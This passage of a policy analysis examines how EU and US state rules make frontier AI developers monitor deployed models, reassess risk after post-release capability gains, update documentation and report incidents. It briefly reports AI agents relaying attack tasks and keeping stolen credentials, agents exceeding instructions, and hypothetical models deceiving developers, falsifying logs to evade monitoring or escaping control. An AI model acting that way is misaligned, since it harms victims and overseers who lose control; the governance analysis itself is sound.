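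Agents make the problem harder because they split long jobs into small steps. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, much like the agent software in the hypothetical case, which keeps notes and shares out the work. A developer that looks for misuse across sessions can evidently come across new scaffolds, and it would be sensible to include them in its next capability test.

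Anthropic responded to the problem by keeping more data. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention by default for its most capable models, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Automated systems examine the data. Staff can read a conversation only if the systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Each access is recorded in a log that staff can't alter. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this policy in November 2026, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

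Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The company expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

OpenAI took a different approach that month with Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert and choose whether to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing the system and that OpenAI planned a wider release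 in September.

Anthropic has since taken similar steps. By late November it was offering some customers a temporary zero-retention option for their internal applications, and had opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. As Pogorelec describes the safeguards, automated systems analyse conversations in storage that the customer controls, and send the customer's security team a case file without prompts or answers. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards itself.

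Both designs seem a reasonable compromise for catching misuse. They may also catch agents that go beyond their instructions, which helps the developer understand the model's propensities. They are less suited to detecting gains in capability. A developer can't tell from an alert marked "cyberattack, high severity" whether the attack worked, or whether a new scaffold made it possible. To find out, somebody has to read the record or repeat the attempt. A customer who builds a much more capable agent for honest work may not set off an alert.

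The Code accommodates these arrangements. It lists "privacy-preserving" logging as one of eleven examples. A Signatory with many zero-retention customers could reasonably rely more on outside evaluators and its own repeated tests, but it would have to show that the combination is appropriate to the risk.

### What a developer can see of downloaded weights

To monitor downloaded copies of a model, the developer has to rely on public sources and on people who volunteer information. It can search repositories for fine-tuned versions and agent software, follow leaderboards, and test whatever it finds. This works for projects whose makers want attention, but works badly for a criminal group or a company that treats its improved model as a trade secret.

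The Code is meant to help developers get information from people who build on their models. Signatories must tell downstream modifiers, downstream providers and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. According to the recitals, the introductory statements that guide how to read the Code, cooperation with these groups may also involve agreements to share information about risk. For example, a developer could use a commercial licence to require a customer such as Cursor to report its test results, though the recital doesn't oblige the developer to do so. An anonymous downloader is unlikely to report anything, whatever the licence requires.

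The developer has more control over when it gives up its ability to monitor how the model is used. The Code's examples of safeguards include expanding access gradually based on monitoring, and not offering the weights for download at first. A company could run a new model on its own servers for six months, study how people use it and what scaffolds they build, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. It would have much better evidence for that decision, but it would still be judging the model by the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that exist at the time.

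## What obliges a developer to assess the risks again

Monitoring does little good if the developer can ignore the results. Under the Code, a company must redo its risk assessment once it has good reason to think the old one no longer holds. The three state laws require less. Developers must publish a new report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model, and large developers must explain how they decide what counts as substantial.

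### The test in Measure 7.6

Measure 7.6 requires a Signatory to update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Under Measure 1.2, the same condition also triggers a full risk assessment.

In the full assessment that Samwald and colleagues describe, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of its earlier assessment that still applies. If the risks are too high, it may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

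"Reasonable grounds" requires fairly little evidence. A credible result from an outside evaluator should be enough, even if the company hasn't yet reproduced it. "Materially undermined" is harder to apply, because it depends on why the company accepted the risk. Developers often rely on what *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls inability arguments, which hold that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The company in the hypothetical case accepted the risk because its model got lost partway through the network. Agent software that gets the model through the whole network refutes that argument. If the company had relied on safeguards that block hacking requests, the same software would matter less, as long as the safeguards still worked.

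### What counts as grounds

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds, and a company can have others. For post-release gains, the most important is a material change, past or expected, in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. The measure's examples of such changes include further post-training (training after the main run, such as fine-tuning), access to additional tools, and more run-time computing. A change can therefore count even if the weights stay the same. For example, if a company accepted the hacking risk based on tests at 10 million tokens and then raised its customers' token limit fivefold, it would struggle to argue that the change was immaterial, given AISI's results with larger token budgets.

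Another example is a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems. Suppose customers first use a model to draft emails, and a year later many let it run unattended in the control software of power stations. The model may be no more capable than before, but a mistake could now do far more damage. The wording isn't limited to systems that the developer builds, so it can include agents that others build around the model.

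Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for reassessment, including those that involve a "similar model". The glossary defines a similar model by its capabilities, propensities and affordances, as far as the Signatory knows them, and the model can come from another developer. If an agent running on one company's model almost shuts down a hospital, a rival with a similar model may have to reconsider its own assessment.

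A company may also have grounds to reassess if it learns that its tests were misleading or that better testing methods now exist. Grading errors like those in CORE-Bench would be a good reason to reassess if they turned up in a hacking test. The company in the hypothetical case therefore doesn't have to settle whether the programmer's software added a capability or revealed one that was already there. It has grounds to reassess either way, because either the model has changed or the original assessment was inaccurate.

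### Conditions the developer writes down in advance

The remaining example in Measure 7.6 is that a condition the company listed in the Model Report has been met. Measure 7.2(2) requires every Model Report to describe "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. The hypothetical company might have written that its justification would fail if any public scaffold got the model through a comparable test network. It would then have found it hard to dispute that the change was material when the programmer's software appeared.

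The requirement covers only conditions the company could reasonably foresee, but better scaffolds and cheaper tokens are among the most predictable developments in the field. The Code's recitals also recognise that a risk assessment should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software that may integrate the model and the computing power available at run time. A company would therefore find it hard to justify leaving these out of its list of conditions.

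A bigger problem is that vague claims are hard to refute. One good test can refute a company's claim that its model can't complete a network attack that takes an expert 20 hours, but almost nothing can refute a claim that the risk is low in light of all the evidence. Although the Code requires a "detailed justification", a company that writes a precise one makes it easier for others to prove that it must reassess. The AI Office can object to a vague justification when it reads the report, but the public usually can't because the full report is confidential.

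### When the new assessment has to be finished

A company that deliberately changes its model must finish the assessment and the updated Model Report before putting the change on the market.

For everything else, the company "should" complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds. The Code specifies no number of days, but it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so the tests alone would normally take about a month. The model can stay on sale in the meantime unless the company finds the risk unacceptable or can foresee that it soon will be, in which case Measure 4.2 requires the company to act before going on. Because the time runs from awareness, a company could gain by not looking for problems, although it would then be neglecting its monitoring duty.

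The Code also has a calendar rule. A Signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, and the update has to rest on a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
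- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The six-month rule is useful against gradual change. A company might make ten small improvements, none material on its own, that together make the model much more capable. The first exception doesn't contain the word "materially", so on a literal reading the six-month duty still applies even if the changes are small.

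The rule is weaker for older models. A company that releases a much stronger model every four months may never have to do a six-month update, because each model may no longer be among its most capable by then. People can still build better scaffolds for the older models. For those models, the company would have to rely on the general test of reasonable grounds, which applies until it retires them.

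Measure 1.3 requires a yearly review of the company's safety framework rather than of any one model. The review is due every 12 months from the date a model goes on the market, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The company must check whether its procedures suit the way it expects to develop and release models over the next year, and record any cases where it broke its own rules, with the reasons. A material change in one model's capabilities can bring the review forward, for example if the framework's highest risk tier no longer describes what the model can do.

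### Models that are similarly safe

Developers often release a smaller, cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. The Code requires less work from them if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the developer's own, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

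The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference, such as access to more tools or weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. A model can qualify for one risk but not another. If a model qualifies, the developer can skip independent outside testing before release as well as the six-month updates.

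Comparing scores can be seriously misleading if the scaffold is poor. On CORE-Bench, a developer that used only the testers' standard scaffold could have concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 was less capable than the older Opus 4.1, even though Opus 4.5 easily beat it in Claude Code. The Code guards against this by applying the same elicitation rules to the benchmarks as to other evaluations, so a developer can't claim the exemption based on a quick test in a weak scaffold.

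A model can lose the exemption without changing. If someone shows that the reference model is more dangerous than the developer thought, that model may no longer be a safe reference, and every exemption that depends on it is in doubt. The developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. Six months seems long for a model with a newly discovered hacking ability, but the exemption never removed the duty to reassess on reasonable grounds, so the developer has to reassess sooner if the same discovery undermines the justification for the new model.

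### "Substantially modified" in the state laws

SB 53 has no equivalent of Measure 7.6. Under section 22757.12(c), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. A developer that deploys neither does not have to publish a new report, even if its existing model turns out to be much more capable than expected.

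Even when a report is due, it's unclear whether the developer must do a new assessment. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the law requires one. The California Legislature's text requires a large developer to include summaries of the assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework. Under that wording, the framework determines how much testing an update gets. In practice, a developer that published a report on a major update with no assessment to summarise would face questions.

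The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The developer must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates" to the framework itself, and the word "any" suggests that it could have none apart from the required yearly review. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so nothing obliges them to publish a definition. JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* advises developers to include a definition in their internal policy, and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes.

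It's debatable whether new tools or longer run times can make a model "substantially modified". SB 53's definition of a frontier model refers to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications", which suggests changes made through training. But the law defines an AI model broadly, as "an engineered or machine-based system", and a system could include the software that connects the model to its tools. The law doesn't make the developer's own definition final, so a court could decide that an update was substantial even though the developer's framework had excluded it.

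New York and Illinois use the same trigger. The New York State Senate's text requires more detail, so a sentence promising to decide case by case would probably not be enough there. In Illinois, the reporting duty appears to start a year before the framework duty, so throughout 2027 the state will require reports on substantially modified models without requiring anyone to explain what "substantially modified" means. From 2028, Illinois's mandatory yearly audit will cover both the reporting duty and the framework, so auditors will have to judge which updates should have led to a report.

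### How developers have written their triggers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, is meant to satisfy both California and EU law, but it doesn't explain when a model counts as substantially modified. The closest passage covers updates to Model Reports and applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI could apply the same criteria in California, but the document doesn't commit it to doing so. This omission is hard to reconcile with section 22757.12(a)(6).

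The passage on EU models adopts the Code's general test, but its examples are narrower:

| | Measure 7.6 of the Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Capabilities, propensities or affordances change, for example through post-training, tools or run-time computing | Capabilities change through further post-training |
| Use and integrations | Use, or integrations into AI systems, change materially | Use, or integrations into OpenAI's systems, materially increase risk |
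| Incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models | A serious incident |
| Every six months | Update the report unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

These are only examples, and OpenAI calls the document a public summary of the framework it uses for the Code, so the full version may be closer to Measure 7.6. Where the two differ, the Code's text is what OpenAI signed. Still, an employee who followed the public version could easily conclude that a new tool or a longer run time doesn't call for a new assessment. The framework handles the uncertainty of tests better. It treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving.

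xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, connects the reassessment of hacking risk to new releases. At that time, outside tests had found xAI's models less capable at hacking than a human professional, so the company relied on training and instructing them to refuse harmful requests. It promised to reassess the risk "in future releases". This is an inability argument, and a better scaffold could undermine it between two releases. As a Signatory of the Code's safety chapter, xAI would then have to reassess without waiting for the next model.

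Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and has also proposed a federal transparency law. The proposed law would have developers update their published documentation "if models are substantially modified", but Anthropic's outline of it doesn't define that phrase.

### One update under both regimes

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer in the US. It releases a hosted model on 15 October 2026. On 1 March 2027, it wants to release an update that lets the model operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard (computer use) and work on a task for twelve hours instead of one. The update doesn't change the model's weights.

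Computer use gives the model additional tools, and longer runs need more run-time computing. The Code fairly clearly requires the company to finish a full assessment before 1 March unless it can show that neither change materially weakens its justification. The company might reuse an earlier test of what the model knows about viruses, but not a hacking test in which the model worked for an hour without a computer to control. It should start by 1 February to allow 20 business days for the new tests.

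In California, whether the company must publish a new transparency report depends first on which changes its framework covers. If it covers any change that could materially raise a catastrophic risk, the report is due by 1 March. If it covers only changes to the weights, the company will say no report is due, and the state would have to argue that the framework's definition is too narrow.

| Date | Under the Code | Under SB 53 |
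|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2026 | Full assessment and Model Report complete | Transparency report published |
| 1 February 2027 | Sensible latest start for new tests | No step required |
| 1 March 2027 | New assessment and updated Model Report complete before release | New transparency report, if the update counts as a substantial modification |
| Late August 2027 | Next six-month update, unless an exception applies | No step required |
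| By 15 October 2027 | Yearly framework assessment | Yearly framework review, on the company's own schedule |

New York and Illinois would have the same reporting rule in force by then. If the company released the computer-use feature in March and raised the time limit in several small steps over the summer, it might treat each step as too minor for a new report in any of the three states. The August update under the Code would cover all the steps together.

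### Are self-written triggers worth having?

Under California's approach, a company writes its own trigger for reassessment and can therefore write one that is never met. OpenAI's framework suggests that a company can also leave the trigger out. Loose wording is a further problem. In a February 2026 dispute reported by Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". A regulator will have trouble proving that a company broke its own rule if the company can reasonably claim two readings of it.

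Companies can also choose which promises they are legally bound to keep. OpenAI's later framework for SB 53 is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. The voluntary policies can go further than the law requires, but SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the compliance frameworks. The voluntary policies can still have legal consequences, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

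A company can also narrow its definition later. *Silent Revision* (2026), which collects every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, argues that the European and Californian rules are "content with a snapshot" of the revised document. This criticism is a little harsh, since the Code requires a log of changes and California requires a published justification. But the justification is due only within 30 days of the change, so a company could narrow its definition, release an update without a report and explain itself afterwards. California also requires the justification only for a "material modification", which SB 53 doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025).

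The usual defence is that fixed technical triggers go out of date. Anthropic argues for public standards that don't "lock in specific technical approaches", and the evidence on post-release gains largely supports this. Requiring a new assessment only after further training would have missed Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench. But reassessing for every new scaffold would often waste effort, since METR found no gain from Claude Code or Codex on its own tasks. Even companies' own measures need replacing. xAI lists the benchmarks it uses for dangerous knowledge and hacking, and reserves the right to change them as better ones appear.

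Publishing definitions of "substantial modification" also has some value, because outsiders can only compare definitions that are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that public comparison lets regulators find gaps and shows that stronger commitments are feasible. If one developer counts new tools as a substantial modification and another doesn't, the second will have to explain why.

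As with monitoring, the speed of change is a good reason not to write a number of tokens or training operations into law, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole question to the developer. Measure 7.6 sets a test that doesn't depend on any particular technique, gives current techniques as examples, and adds a six-month deadline in case nobody notices a change. California could adopt something similar and still let each company work out the details.

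Some states could change the rule more easily than others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology can recommend new versions of key definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general update definitions directly. New York's new office can issue regulations, so it may be able to set a minimum meaning for "substantially modified" without new legislation.

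## Keeping the documents current

After a reassessment, the developer must record its findings and report them. Under the Code, they go mainly to the AI Office, in a long and confidential report. The state laws require public documents, which contain much less and don't have to change unless the model does. EU law also requires a separate file for businesses that build on the model.

| Document | Who receives it | Deadline | How long the developer keeps it |
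|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (the Code) | AI Office | By release; updates within 5 business days of approval | Underlying documentation: 10 years from release |
| Model Documentation (AI Act and the Code) | Downstream providers; AI Office on request | Ready at release; 14 days to answer downstream providers' questions | Old versions: 10 years from release |
| Transparency report (state laws) | Public | By release of a new or substantially modified model | Redacted passages: 5 years |
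| Safety framework (state laws) | Public | Within 30 days of a material change | Redacted passages: 5 years |

### What the AI Office receives

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, a company's Model Report must justify its decision to accept the risks. It must also describe the model's versions and uses, its safeguards and their limits, and how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Finally, the report must give all the relevant test results and explain how the company ran each test and elicited the model's capabilities.

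The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These could help the AI Office spot a likely post-release gain. In the hypothetical case, an official reading the samples might see the model repeating failed attempts and suspect that note-keeping software would solve the problem.

The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. If the company assumed in its report that customers would use the model as a chatbot, but most now run it as an agent, the AI Office can see which part of the argument is out of date.

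When a company updates its report, it has to revise all this information to match the new assessment. It also has to include a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why it changed the report. The AI Office could learn from a good changelog whether the company was responding to its own monitoring, an outside test or an incident.

After "confirming" an update, which means obtaining the approvals that its own rules require, the company has five business days to give it to the AI Office. Suppose a company approves an updated report on Monday 1 March 2027 and releases the changed model that day. The AI Office may not receive the updated report until 8 March. For a new model, the report must arrive by the release date.

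A company can delay either kind of report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report without delay, containing its justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to contain the test results, so the AI Office could have the company's justification for about three weeks without most of the evidence for it.

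The AI Office gets the full text, except what national security law requires the company to remove. The same five-day limit applies to changes in the company's safety framework, which also needs a changelog. Small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their Model Reports.

The public sees far less, because a Signatory must publish summaries of its Model Reports and their updates only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries describe the assessment results and safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove commercially sensitive information or details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

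Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a full account of a hacking test could help an attacker. But the secrecy also means a researcher who reports a dangerous new scaffold may never learn whether the company changed its assessment.

### What downstream providers receive

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date for the authorities and a second set of information up to date for downstream providers. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, exempts some open-source models from both duties, but not those with systemic risk.

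The Code combines the two sets in a Model Documentation Form, which Signatories can use or replace with their own document. The form has a column for each audience. Downstream providers should receive their part without having to ask, while the AI Office must request what it needs and state why. National authorities get information through the AI Office, for example when they need it to check a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model.

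The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires a Signatory to update this documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model. The Signatory must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. Because the period starts at release, a Signatory that replaces a version after eight years needs to keep the old one for only two more.

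The minimum contents are mostly practical. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, licence, architecture, size, accepted formats and information about its training data. It also covers how the model can interact with outside software and the tools a business needs to integrate it. A company building an agent would learn how to connect the model to a command line, but the list has no entry for what the model can do once connected or for the results of risk assessments.

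Article 53 requires the information to cover the items on the list and also to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Under the Code, a downstream provider can ask for more information if it needs it to gain that understanding or to meet its own duties under the Act. The Signatory must normally answer within 14 days, though it can protect trade secrets.

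In the hypothetical case, a business that wanted to sell the model with the programmer's agent software could ask the developer whether the model can attack networks when it keeps notes and runs unattended. That question seems directly about a capability that matters for the integration. But the business would have to know to ask, because nothing in Annex XII clearly requires the developer to warn existing customers about a new finding of this kind. The developer of an open-weight model can't contact people who downloaded the weights anonymously. Its best option is to publish the documentation beside the weights, which the Code encourages Signatories to consider.

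### What the states make public

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report that gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can include all this in a system card, the long document on tests and safeguards that many developers already publish with a new model.

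A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework sets out the company's general procedures, so an update need not include new information about any particular model.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. For example, a company could leave out the steps its model used to break into a test network and explain that it had removed attack details for public safety. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin or how long the public version must stay online.

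New York and Illinois have largely copied these rules. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. That is nearly right, but New York requires more detail in the framework. New York's new office may also require companies to send it their frameworks directly.

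The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that large developers provide their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make models easier to compare. From 2028, outside auditors will be able to read the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. It must keep the full report until five years after the model's deployment ends.

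A company must publish a new transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so an old report can become wrong and stay published. In the hypothetical case, that would happen to a statement in a summary that the model couldn't get through a well-defended network. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't expressly require a company to update a statement that was accurate when made.

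New York requires large developers to update one document between releases, their disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires each large developer to file this statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A large developer may therefore have to tell the state promptly about a new owner, but not about a new scaffold that makes its model more dangerous, unless the scaffold leads to a reportable incident.

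### The revisions to one system card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, when it released the models, and the card's changelog lists two later revisions.

The first revision followed two days later, mainly because Anthropic had changed a safeguard. Fable 5 has automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop people using it for work such as building the training systems of rival frontier models. After the change, a request that triggers this filter goes to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard throughout the card, removed a footnote that no longer applied, and corrected several labels and minor errors.

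The second revision, on 25 June, only corrected the document. For 16 days, the summary had given the wrong rating for the model's alignment risk, which is roughly the risk that it causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. The rating was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text, and Anthropic changed the summary to match. It also fixed a link and the description of how it had graded one test.

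Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, rates the risk as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed its assessment because it had become less certain after incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests, which it had discussed in its August risk report.

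The changelog of the original Fable 5 card ends on 25 June, before this change, so readers had to look for Anthropic's latest view in the August report or the next model's card. SB 53 doesn't appear to require more, because new evidence about risk is not a modification of the model. Under the Code, the same evidence could be grounds for updating Fable 5's Model Report if it materially undermined the original justification. The public can't tell whether Anthropic updated the report.

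Developers sometimes revise a system card because their testing has improved. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered one web-search score in the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026) from 83.97% to 83.73%, after a better check for cheating found three more answers that shouldn't have counted. The change was too small to affect a risk assessment, but it shows that a company can correct a public document without releasing a new model.

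OpenAI has published separate addenda to its GPT-5 system card. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), dated 15 September, covered GPT-5-Codex, a version with further training for programming. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, followed an update to how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress. A later addendum gave safety results for the GPT-5.1 versions, including tests for emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

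OpenAI deployed the update to how its model responds to people in distress on 3 October, 24 days before it published the addendum. SB 53 was not yet in force. A large developer that did the same today would be publishing late under SB 53 if the update counted as a substantial modification.

### What comes back to the developer

Most of the required information goes from the developer to the people who build on its model. Article 53 doesn't require downstream providers to send anything back. The Model Documentation Form has an entry where a company releasing a fine-tuned model names the models it started from, but the form goes to the authorities and that company's own customers, not to the original developer.

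A developer can still learn something about how customers use its model from the questions they ask. For example, a customer that asks how the model behaves during a twelve-hour unattended run is probably building a product that runs unattended for long periods. Otherwise, the developer depends on its monitoring, voluntary reports of problems, and any reporting its contracts require.

The state laws don't fill this gap because they don't cover companies that only build on other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same interpretation of New York's law. The maker of an agent therefore has no duty to give test results to the model's developer.

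On the developer's side, Measure 10.1(2) of the Code requires a Signatory to keep a detailed, current description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, including how the software components work together, and to provide it to the AI Office on request. The duty applies only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The duty appears to come from Annex XI of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which requires a description of the system architecture "where applicable" and doesn't mention awareness.

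In its plain meaning, "aware" covers what the company actually knows, not everything it could have found out. The company knows how its own products work, so it has to describe those fully. For a customer's private agent, it may know only what the customer has told it and what it can work out from the agent's requests. In the hypothetical case, the company would not have to describe the programmer's software until someone at the company learned of it. It would then have to describe how the software works with the model, as far as it knew.

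A company that chose not to look would neglect its separate duty to monitor. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting it to serve the purpose of assessing and reducing risk, so the AI Office would have good grounds to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

At the other extreme, a popular model may have thousands of public scaffolds, and describing each one in detail would waste time. The recitals allow the level of detail to depend on the risk, so a sensible file would describe the most widely used integrations and any that noticeably increase a dangerous capability. But Measure 10.1(2) requires only a description, so a company could document the programmer's software accurately without running the model in it, unless what it had learned also gave it grounds for a new assessment.

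## Reporting incidents

A developer whose model causes serious harm usually has to tell a regulator within days. The EU and the three states all have such a rule, but they define reportable events differently. None requires an incident report simply because someone has found that a released model is more dangerous than its developer thought.

### What counts as an incident

The EU term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

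- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report any incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death. An indirect case would be a nurse giving a fatal dose because a chatbot miscalculated it. The provider must report the incident to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

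The Code also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. A Signatory could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms the Act lists. That reading fits poorly with the Code's mention of stolen weights, since a theft may harm nobody at first. But a company that hasn't signed the Code could rely on the Act's shorter list.

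The state term is "critical safety incident". California, New York and Illinois define it identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
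3. The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception doesn't count.

California's SB 53 originally defined incidents more broadly. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a late change to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The law's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, under which the theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what a developer must report.

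The two definitions overlap less than their names suggest:

| Event | EU serious incident? | State critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong dosage advice kills one patient | Yes | No |
| Thieves steal a model's weights and hurt nobody | Yes, under the Code's wording | No |
| A criminal uses a model in a cyberattack that seriously injures ten people | Yes | No |
| A model falsifies its logs to escape its developer's monitoring, showing a much higher catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless harm follows | Yes |
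| An agent escapes its user's control and kills someone | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher shows on a test network that a new scaffold lets a model attack hospitals | No | No |

In California and New York, whether an attack counts as a critical safety incident depends largely on who was directing the model. The criminal's attack doesn't count because the model did what its user wanted and the injuries fell short of the catastrophic threshold. If the model had attacked the same people against its user's wishes, one injury would have been enough for it to count. Neither state defines "loss of control", so companies could reasonably disagree about whether the term covers an agent that takes a vague instruction too far.

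### Deadlines and what starts them

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

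The shorter deadlines for infrastructure and cyberattacks presumably reflect how quickly such problems can spread to other victims.

The reporting period starts when the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be some time after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Under the Code, OpenAI's five days would have begun only when it made that connection.

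Samwald and colleagues require a Signatory to look for incidents rather than wait for victims to report them. It must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5.

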